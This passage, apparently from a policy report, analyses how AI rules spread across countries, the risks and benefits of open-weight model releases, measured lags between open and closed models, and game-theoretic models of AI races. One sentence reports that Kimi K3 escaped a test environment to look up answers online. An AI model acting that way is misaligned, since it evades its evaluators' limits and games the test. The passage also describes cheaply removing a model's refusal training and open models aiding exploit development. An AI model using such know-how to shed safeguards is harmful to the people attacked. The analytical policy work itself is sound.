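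Brazil's bill, PL 2338/2023, is closer to the European model and has stalled. The Senate approved it in December 2024. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote while the chamber worked on the text and sought a deal with the Senate, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Startupi reported in July, in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), that the vote would have to wait until after the October elections. The bill was still in the chamber in early November. It also departs from the Act in places, and would, for example, make AI developers pay copyright holders, as Caldero (2026) explains in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*.

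In early December the same chamber passed a different bill, which would stop large platforms from favoring their own products (Vilanova, 2026, *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*). The EU's Digital Markets Act contains a similar rule. Brazilian legislators are evidently still willing to pass European-style rules, so the delay probably has more to do with AI than with reluctance to follow the EU.

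The EU's influence elsewhere has been mixed. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that American lawyers describe as influenced by the EU, then postponed it. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that, like the EU's, sorts AI systems by risk. Japan's 2025 law mostly promotes innovation, and China has continued to write its own rules. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to borrow more from the EU than the United States would, but so far this has proved wrong, at least if American states count.

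CEPA attributes the slow spread to the Act's complexity, the cost of complying before a product is on sale, and many governments' expectation that AI will do more good than harm. Almada adds that some countries lack the experts to apply such a law and others want to make their own choices. Events so far have been closer to Engler's forecast than to Siegmann and Anderljung's, although none of them predicted that the EU would postpone the rules on which their forecasts depended.

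### Does the spread of rules make the world safer?

A copied law reduces risk only if it changes something the original hasn't. Suppose the EU has led a developer to remove dangerous biology papers from its training data. If Brazil then requires the same thing, the model does not change. The Brazilian law would keep the requirement in force if the EU repealed its rule or the developer left Europe. It would also make leaving less attractive, because the developer would have to give up two markets instead of one to avoid the requirement. But for rules on local uses such as hiring, each additional law can protect people whom the others don't cover.

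Copying can also spread a law's defects. Almada and Radu argue that the EU AI Act will spread its defects in protecting fundamental rights. The EU's treaties give it broad power to legislate on the single market but no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the Act largely as a product-safety law. Such laws treat risk as the probability of harm times its severity, which works for a toy that might choke a child but not for the slow effect of many small intrusions on privacy. The Act also leaves much of the detail to private standards bodies, whose technical discussions are seldom open to the public.

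Most other countries could legislate on rights directly. Almada and Radu fear that if these countries copy the EU instead, they will import a weakness they had no legal reason to accept, and companies and users everywhere may assume that a certified system respects people's rights. They call this a side effect of the Brussels effect. But the EU's approach suits catastrophic risk fairly well, because harms such as deaths from a pathogen can be described by their probability and severity. A country could sensibly copy the EU's duties for frontier models and write its own law on discrimination.

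Other critics object to the burden that EU rules place on poorer countries. In *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, Bhatti (2026) accuses the EU of "regulatory imperialism". The paper's publisher, the Center for Data Innovation, is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies and generally opposes strict regulation of them. Bhatti argues that poorer countries adopt European rules to keep access to European markets, although they had no say in writing the rules and lack the officials to enforce them. Kenya, for example, adopted a data law based on the GDPR but did not receive the EU decision that would let personal data flow to it freely.

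The complaint about representation is fair and recalls the all-affected principle. The evidence on cost is weaker. Bhatti cites a study that found data restrictions reduced South Africa's gross output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, so almost none of that loss can come from copying it. Bhatti also blames the GDPR for rules that force companies to store data within a country, but the GDPR itself sets conditions on sending data abroad and does not generally require local storage.

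ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* makes a similar case on behalf of American companies. It reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours, a year's work for 355 engineers, complying with the Digital Markets Act, and argues that such burdens help Chinese competitors. Most of its figures concern competition and privacy law, so they do not measure the burden of the AI Act, but they suggest how much time safety staff could lose to paperwork under a widely copied rule.

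Loosening can spread too. If a company applies a European safeguard worldwide only because making two versions is expensive, it may drop the safeguard worldwide once the EU no longer requires it. Copied laws offer some protection, since they stay in force until the countries that passed them repeal them. But a legislature that is still debating may take a European delay as a reason to wait. Korea confirmed its grace period in January 2026, two months after the Commission proposed the European delays, though the timing alone does not show that one influenced the other. A fair score would also have to count the EU's effect on S when it weakens its rules.

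Uniform rules carry a further risk, which Almada calls a regulatory monoculture. Many frontier laws now use computing power to determine which models they cover. If developers learn to build dangerous models with much less computing power, none of those laws will cover them. Crum prefers a process in which governments try different rules, watch one another's results and copy what works. This is attractive while nobody knows which safeguards are best, but it would be a poor way to learn about catastrophes, because one failed experiment could harm everyone.

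### A London effect

A country much smaller than the EU might also influence frontier developers. Caputo and colleagues report on a meeting of experts in late 2024, when the British government was preparing a bill on frontier AI. They proposed a "London effect", in which a narrow, well-designed British law would shape what foreign developers do and give other governments a model to copy. Britain could rely on assurances from trustworthy foreign regulators and keep the power to act directly in an emergency. They also suggested offering free evaluations to developers of open-weight models, who might otherwise stay outside the system.

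Britain meets some of Bradford's conditions better than others. Its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, gives it unusual expertise, and Caputo and colleagues considered it the world leader in this work. Duties on how a frontier model is tested and trained are also the kind most likely to affect the version sold everywhere. But Britain has less than a sixth of the EU's population, so a developer loses much less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU.

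The size of a country's market limits how costly its requirements can be before companies prefer to leave. Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year in Britain. It will probably accept a test that costs $10 million, and if the test reveals a dangerous flaw, it may well fix the model for everyone. If complying with British law instead meant delaying the model's worldwide release at a cost of $500 million, the developer would do better to launch elsewhere first and delay only the British release. Britain could require more if other regulators accepted its test results, because a single evaluation would then give the developer access to several markets.

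## Openly released models and their effects abroad

Foreign developers follow EU or British rules mainly to keep their customers there. A developer that publishes its model's weights may have no customers there to lose, and people everywhere can use the model anyway. A government's rules on what its developers may publish therefore affect people abroad more directly than almost any other AI rules.

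*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that others can study how the developer made them. An open-weight model may be released without the data and code, but people need only the weights to misuse it.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can ban a user, watch for attacks, add a filter or take the model offline, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026. Nobody could do that to a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

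The safeguards inside an open-weight model are also easy to remove. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the refusal training of Meta's Llama 2 with one chip and less than $200. Some newer models rarely refuse harmful requests in the first place. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by Moonshot, another Chinese company, also helped with attacks without objecting.

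An importing country can block a foreign chatbot, as China does, but weights are files that people can copy and pass on. Large models are somewhat harder to copy and run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Holding them in memory takes at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $36 an hour to rent. A government can make hosting companies on its territory check who rents such machines, but it can't do the same abroad. Size also becomes less of an obstacle over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

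Even if a country blocked every foreign AI model, it would protect itself only from misuse by its own residents. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes several ways American officials considered discouraging the use of Chinese models, including cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing. These measures could make American companies less dependent on Chinese technology, but they would not stop a criminal in a third country from using a Chinese model to attack an American hospital.

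### The marginal effect of a release

The marginal effect of a release is the harm and benefit it adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. Suppose a new open-weight model adds 10 units of expected harm through misuse and 4 units of benefit each month. If no equal model appears for two years, the release adds 240 units of harm and 96 of benefit, a net loss of 144. If another company publishes an equal model after three months, the release adds only 30 units of harm and 12 of benefit, a net loss of 18.

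If a rival will soon match a release, the harm and the benefit due to that release shrink in the same proportion. A developer who argues on these grounds that a release does little harm has to accept that it also does little good. A release that would do more harm than good without the rival still does so, but on a smaller scale.

A short delay in releasing an open model can prevent a lot of harm if defenders use the time. Suppose a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, has revealed flaws in hospital software that the hospitals need three more months to fix. An open model that can exploit the flaws would cause 50 units of harm if released today and none if released in three months. The marginal harm of releasing it today is therefore 50 units, even though an equally capable model is only three months away.

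In Sempere's example, ten people publish the same dangerous model, and each could truthfully say that "someone else would release it anyway." But if all ten had held back, there would have been no harm. The argument also assumes that the others' plans are fixed, but one company's release may push its competitors to publish sooner and gives them a model to build on. The argument deserves some weight when an equivalent model is already available for download, but very little when a developer is only guessing what a competitor will do.

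### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the date when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, on November 4, 2026, the model matched a closed model that had come out 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so by December 3, when K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, it had reached 93 days.

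Studies of hacking ability find longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the best open model matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests of various abilities, found that the lag depends on whether the test questions are public.

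| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

Part of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from timing. The best open model in Barry's comparison was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, because Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Another part comes from which skill is measured. Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, so that model may be further behind in hacking than in general ability.

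The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the type of test. Developers can train on public test questions or similar ones, which raises a model's score more than its usefulness. Long tasks also reveal weaknesses that short ones miss. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed most like a closed model released 4.3 months earlier on 70 narrow hacking tests, but that the gap was longer for multi-step attacks on simulated networks. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* showed that a single index can mislead. Extending the trend on one popular index made the gap vanish on that date, although the average gap over 18 measures had stayed near five months. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days when that date arrived.

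All these figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Companies have stronger models they have not released, so open models are further behind the best existing models than these figures suggest.

The lag between closed and openly released models gives governments abroad some warning. A new hacking ability usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer can restrict it. Defenders then have a few months before anyone can download something similar, which is little time for a hospital with old software. Even a model half a year behind can be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

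The same figures give a rough idea of what one country's release policy can change. On December 3, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models by Raschka's measure, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If China had kept its developers from publishing anything better than Ergo, the best downloadable model would have been 84 days further behind. If the United States had banned open releases instead, the best downloadable model would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the gap would have stayed at 93 days.

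This calculation probably understates China's influence. Amazon had published Ergo only two days earlier, and American companies might publish less if they did not have to compete with free Chinese models. But the calculation still shows that governments can make the same excuse as the ten publishers. A ban by either country achieves little while the other allows releases, and each can cite the other's policy as a reason not to act. Restrictions by both could delay public access to dangerous abilities much longer.

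### What people abroad gain

Open release also greatly benefits countries that have no frontier developers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves using a phone with no signal. A Swiss public consortium has published a national model along with its data and code. Commercial developers would have had little reason to provide any of these. Open models are also cheaper. In August 2026, the best one cost 30% as much as Anthropic's Fable 5 and scored two points lower on a general index.

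Independence from foreign suppliers has mattered more since June 2026, when Anthropic's foreign customers lost two models overnight because of a decision in Washington. A company that runs its own copy of an open model doesn't face that danger. Researchers abroad can also examine the weights directly, which a closed developer rarely allows, and security teams can search confidential code for flaws without sending it to another company. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that open weights help more organizations check their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

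The accounting identity's term for open release, M, includes attacks that defenders prevent with open-weight models, but not benefits such as a better cassava harvest.

Data on where people use open-weight models are poor. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models made up about 17% of downloads and American developers' about 16%. In a January 2026 report, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of AI use at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and found it two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions. American companies restrict or do not offer their services in several of these places. These figures include use of DeepSeek's own free chatbot, so they do not isolate the effect of open weights.

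Download counts also miss most use, because a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to customers in a hundred countries. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that publishing the weights suits Chinese developers, who are short of chips, because it lets them reach users through other companies' data centers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported in August 2026 that a single host was processing about 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day with open models. Nobody can yet say precisely how the benefits and harms of a release are divided among countries.

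### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot announced that, before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it had limited what the model could learn about hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarizes the company's account. The model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily with further training, although Moonshot had not set out to build a hacking model. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

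Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had kept the security material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. The version with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

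The cut doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The model still solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor, K3. Without the cut, the new training would have raised the share solved by 57.2 percentage points, and the cut removed 9.5 of those, about a sixth. Much hacking skill is ordinary programming skill, so a developer can't remove all of it without making the model worse at the work people want it for.

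Attackers could also use DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model that scored 85.7% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Releasing Kimi at full strength would have raised the best score among open models by 4.8 points, so the precaution made about half the difference that Kimi's 9.5-point drop suggests. The released version did not raise the best score, but it may still help attackers somewhat, because the two models could fail on different tasks and an attacker can try both. An attacker with enough chips and hacking data could also train the missing ability back in, though for a model of this size that would cost far more than removing refusals.

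Moonshot says it aims to avoid open releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Comparing it with closed models is a weak test of marginal harm. The developer of a closed model can refuse an attacker's request or close the account, so an attacker may not be able to use the stronger model. DeepSeek's open model is the better comparison. As closed models get better at hacking, Moonshot's principle would also allow open ones to follow a few months behind, however dangerous they become.

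How much credit China's AI regime deserves depends on what Moonshot would have done without it. On October 16, a week before the announcement, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. Moonshot must have decided what to leave out of training well before then, so the proposal almost certainly did not cause that decision. But the company may have expected it, because officials had reportedly talked with other Chinese developers by July about limiting foreign access to advanced models.

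It also had reasons from outside China. The British and American governments had jointly tested K3's hacking ability before its weights were due, and K3 had drawn criticism in August for escaping a test environment to look up answers online. That summer, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights over hacking risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two such decisions within a few months suggest some common pressure, but they don't show whether it came from Beijing, customers or foreign critics.

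If a judge thinks there is a one-in-four chance that Moonshot would have kept the hacking data without the prospect of Chinese rules, the judge should credit the regime with a quarter of the benefit. The rest of the credit belongs to the company or to others who influenced it. China would deserve more credit if it required developers to exclude such data, since the next developer may be less careful.

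Under this way of assigning credit, if a country has no rules on open release, M is zero even if its developers' models cause a disaster, because they would have published the same models without the regime. Judging an omission requires a baseline policy that the government could realistically have adopted, such as a required test before publication.

### Release policy in the United States, the EU and China

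American policy is stricter on closed models than on open ones. The White House left American open-weight models out of its voluntary pre-release testing, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government may want to review an open model later if its abilities increase sharply. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by July the administration had begun to decide which organizations could have access to the newest closed models.

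The exemption for open models has some logic, because closed models usually reach a dangerous ability first, and testing them gives warning of what open ones will soon do. But these tests don't show what a particular open model can do or whether its developer took precautions. Officials can also correct a mistake about a closed model after its release, which is much harder with an open one. Amazon, which publishes the leading American open model, is not among the six companies that signed the White House accord.

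US export law has a similar gap, because it generally does not cover information that its owner has published. The Biden administration's rule on exporting model weights, which the next administration dropped, kept that exception. Under it, a developer could have needed a license to send its weights to one foreign company, but not to publish them for everyone.

California's SB 53 makes no exception for open models, and it counts deaths abroad. The law disregards dangerous information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, but not if the only other sources are similar AI models. A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk by arguing that a competitor's chatbot provides the same information.

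The EU's AI Act exempts most open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. It does not require approval before release. If the AI Office later finds a serious problem, it can order the developer to withdraw or recall the model, but this would achieve little once people have copies. The Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, so it is unclear whether developers must assess harm that falls only on people elsewhere.

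China's proposed export controls depend more on how a model leaves the country. They would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover putting models with restricted technology on foreign computers, but not serving foreigners through a website or app. That distinction makes sense for safety, because a developer that runs the service can still cut off an attacker.

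The draft, however, offers simplified licensing for open releases and does not cover technology that is already public. Its effect abroad would depend largely on whether officials examined a model's hacking ability before granting the simplified license. The ministry's stated concerns are critical infrastructure and national security. The draft would also ban exporting models trained on China's "core data", according to AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026). That rule would protect Chinese secrets rather than foreign users.

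Of these policies, only California's clearly counts foreign victims, and even it does not require developers to weigh harm abroad against the benefits. Importing countries have had to do much of the checking themselves. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, ran the tests described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on a test of attacks against the Chrome browser, more than any earlier open model, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The two governments had eleven days to test K3 before the planned release of its weights, and they had no power to stop the release if the result had been worse.

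## What models of technology races say about one country's rules

A rival government's response can cancel out the good that a country's rules do, or add to it. This response is the last term, R, in the accounting identity, and nobody has measured it for AI. Most research on it uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theory can show what someone has to assume to conclude that one country's stricter rules make the world safer or more dangerous, but it can't predict what Beijing or Washington will do.

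### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that many later ones extend. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the AI causes a disaster for everyone.

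A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 in a disaster. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 minus its enmity, a number between 0 and 1. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could overtake it with any level below 0.3. The laggard would then get almost 0.3, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.25, its lead divided by the enmity, where the laggard no longer gains by overtaking. The race then has a 75% chance of ending in disaster, although both teams would be better off if the leader won with complete safety. If enmity were 0.4, the leader could keep its safety level at 0.5.

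Knowing more about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, capability ranging up to 2 and enmity set at 1, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A leader that sees a rival close behind knows it must cut corners to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With five teams that know nobody's capability, the chance of disaster is 60%, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to make its own AI safe.

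### A legal minimum for one team

It is easy to add a law that binds only one team to Armstrong and colleagues' model, though they do not consider one. In the earlier example, the leader has a lead of 0.2 and a safety level of 0.25. A legal minimum of 0.2 would change nothing, because the leader already exceeds it. A minimum of 0.3 would stop the leader from defending its lead. The laggard would then overtake it with a safety level just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster would rise from 75% to 90%.

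In the accounting identity, H is −5 because the law would have cut the risk by 5 percentage points if the laggard had not reacted. The laggard's response adds 20 points, so R is +20 and the total risk rises by 15 points. The leader's government can still report that the risk produced on its territory has fallen to zero, because its developer no longer builds the AI that matters.

A much stricter law does better. If the minimum is 0.9, the laggard can win with a safety level of almost 0.7 and has no reason to go lower, so the chance of disaster falls to about 30%. The break-even point is a minimum of 0.45. But the leader's government would find such a strict law hard to keep, because it guarantees that the leader loses.

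The same minimum of 0.3 works far better in the laggard's country. The laggard can then no longer undercut a leader whose safety level is below 0.5, so the leader can raise its level to nearly 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to about 50%. Applying the minimum to both teams gives the same result.

These swings are large because the higher score always wins and a team can trade any amount of safety for speed. A real developer gains little time by skipping a two-week evaluation, and one that is behind and short of chips might still lose no matter how careless it became.

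### Risk compensation

A country can also reduce danger by making the technology safer, for instance by paying for safety research and publishing the results. Rivals may then take more risks because each one is less dangerous, which is known as risk compensation.

Suppose a government can deploy a modest version of a new AI system with a 5% chance of a disaster that harms everyone, or a powerful version with a 30% chance. It values the powerful version's extra advantage at 15 and a disaster at −100. The extra 25 percentage points of risk add an expected loss of 25, which outweighs the advantage, so it chooses the modest version. Then researchers cut the powerful version's risk to 18%. The added expected loss is now only 13, so the government switches, and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 18%. Only a technique that cut the powerful version's risk below 5% would have reduced the chance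 of disaster. But if the government had already been using the powerful version because it feared its rival more, the same research would have cut the risk from 30% to 18%.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In this model, when the states are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of safety improvements.

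In these models, a close race is not always the most dangerous one. A laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or that has limited capabilities, avoids risky technology until it has caught up. If the laggard is very hostile and close behind, it gambles on cutting corners, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. A rule that slows the leader could therefore raise or lower the risk. Such a rule is most worrying when it brings a distant rival close enough to win by gambling but not close enough to win safely.

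Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies risk compensation in a model of three competing laboratories. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe during an 18-month race. This figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept their pace, the chance would fall to 63%. In the model, however, they move computing power into faster development, and the chance falls only to 66%. For this and larger improvements, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. Most of the benefit remains, but Gan fixes each laboratory's spending on safety, so the laboratories can respond only by speeding up. Gan also applies the model to the White House accord, which requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, the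 accord's audits could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

### How much rivals should know

Several of the laws described earlier make companies publish safety frameworks or report incidents, from which foreign rivals can also learn something about what those companies can do. Whether this is dangerous depends partly on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

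In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the slightest lead wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If k₁ and k₂ are the countries' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first country wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

where m measures decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and over 99% when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety buys a much better chance of victory.

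When countries reveal their capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. In an example with high enmity, open information is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. Openness is therefore more likely to help early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work.

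The historical examples are less convincing than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy worsened the missile race of the late 1950s, because the United States believed it was far behind and hurried to build missiles. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. But it had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after Washington knew it was ahead. The space race is a better example. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the competition was close, President Eisenhower gave the American satellite program new priority, and the United States launched its first satellite within four months.

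*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) is more favorable to openness, because the competitors in its model can react to each other over time. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster grows as the more capable firm gets further ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses at some point until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last. Pausing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that secretly resumes can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

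The two results are compatible. Openness is risky if countries make one choice about safety and cannot revise it, but helpful if each can watch the other and respond. Neither model covers a law that makes only one country's companies disclose what they can do. Those disclosures might reassure a rival that it is not about to lose, or show the rival that it could win.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster progress in safety makes a leader more likely to pause, because the pause would be shorter. This is the opposite of risk compensation. Which effect occurs depends on whether the research shortens a pause or makes a dangerous system just safe enough to tempt someone into using it.

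### A choice between pausing and racing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a country would pause its work on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field, out of pure self-interest. Their model has two countries, and four variables determine what each does:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
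- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing to a careful rival is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win, which is set at 1.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can overcome the capability gap.

Each country chooses either to pause or to race. A country that pauses takes every precaution, and if it wins, its AI is safe. A country that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both countries. The 15% figure is a judgment Roussel and colleagues made after looking at surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control.

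If both countries choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Writing s for a country's chance of avoiding catastrophe if it wins (1 when it pauses, 0.85 when it races), country i's expected payoff against country j is

P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(j wins) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

In a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with a gap of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the leader wins 88% of the time if both countries race or neither does, 97% if only the leader races, and 62% if only the laggard does. The table gives each country's payoff, the leader's first, for three sizes of loss from a catastrophe.

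| Leader / laggard | Chance of catastrophe | Payoffs if C = 1 | Payoffs if C = 2.5 | Payoffs if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race / race | 15% | 0.60, −0.05 | 0.37, −0.27 | 0.15, −0.50 |
| Race / pause | 14.6% | 0.68, −0.12 | 0.46, −0.33 | 0.24, −0.55 |
| Pause / race | 5.7% | 0.57, 0.26 | 0.48, 0.18 | 0.40, 0.09 |
| Pause / pause | 0% | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.12 |

A country's best reply is the policy that gives it the most, given what the other country is doing. When a catastrophe is only as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), the laggard's best reply is always to race. Racing gives it 0.26 instead of 0.12 if the leader pauses, and reduces its loss from 0.12 to 0.05 if the leader races. The leader expects the laggard to race, so it races too, since it gets 0.60 by racing and 0.57 by pausing. Both countries would do better if both paused.

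Raising C changes the leader's choice first. Once C passes about 1.35, the leader does better by pausing even though the laggard races, because its own pause removes most of the danger. At C = 2.5, the leader gets 0.48 for pausing and 0.37 for racing. The laggard still races, since a 38% chance of winning everything is worth the risk. The laggard prefers to pause alongside a pausing leader only once C passes about 3.56. At C = 4, the laggard gets 0.12 for pausing and 0.09 for racing, so both countries pause without a treaty.

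These results are three of the four "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe: Preemption (both countries race), Subversion (only the leader pauses) and Safe Harmony (both pause). The fourth, Trust, appears when the gap between the countries is small. If the gap is zero and everything else stays the same, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable for any C between about 1.6 and 8.9. Each country will pause if it expects the other to, so the result depends on whether they can trust each other.

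### When a one-sided pause helps

In this model, a pause by the leader always makes the world safer, even when it leaves the leader worse off. If the laggard keeps racing, the chance of catastrophe still falls from 15% to 5.7%. The risk from the leader's program falls from 13.2% to zero, while the risk from the laggard's rises from 1.8% to 5.7% because the laggard is more likely to win.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the opposite result for a weak minimum because its laggard becomes more reckless to exploit its opportunity. Roussel and colleagues allow only one kind of racing, which carries the same 15% risk for both countries. If the laggard's AI were more dangerous but the chances of winning stayed the same, the leader's pause would raise world risk only if the laggard's AI had more than a 51% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a one-sided pause would backfire has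 to believe that the laggard is far more careless than the leader, or would become so.

The model also makes pausing unusually attractive, because a "pause" is a temporary halt to maximize safety, after which the country can still win the prize. When both countries pause, the leader still wins 88% of the time. A permanent ban would give up that prize, so the result supports a ban less than the paper's title suggests. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but they can't be used to determine whether a government's C is 1 or 4.

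*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about high stakes. In its model, a catastrophe hurts a country just as much if its rival causes it, so the harm appears on both sides of the decision whether to race and cancels out. The prospect of catastrophe therefore deters no one from racing, however severe it would be.

The payoffs above show that high stakes restrain a country only if its own pause would prevent a good part of the danger. If the leader is racing, the laggard's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 14.6%, so C barely affects the laggard's choice, and it will not pause unless C exceeds 16. If the laggard is racing, the leader's pause lowers the chance from 15% to 5.7%, so C affects the leader's choice much more.

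### When restraint by one country changes nothing

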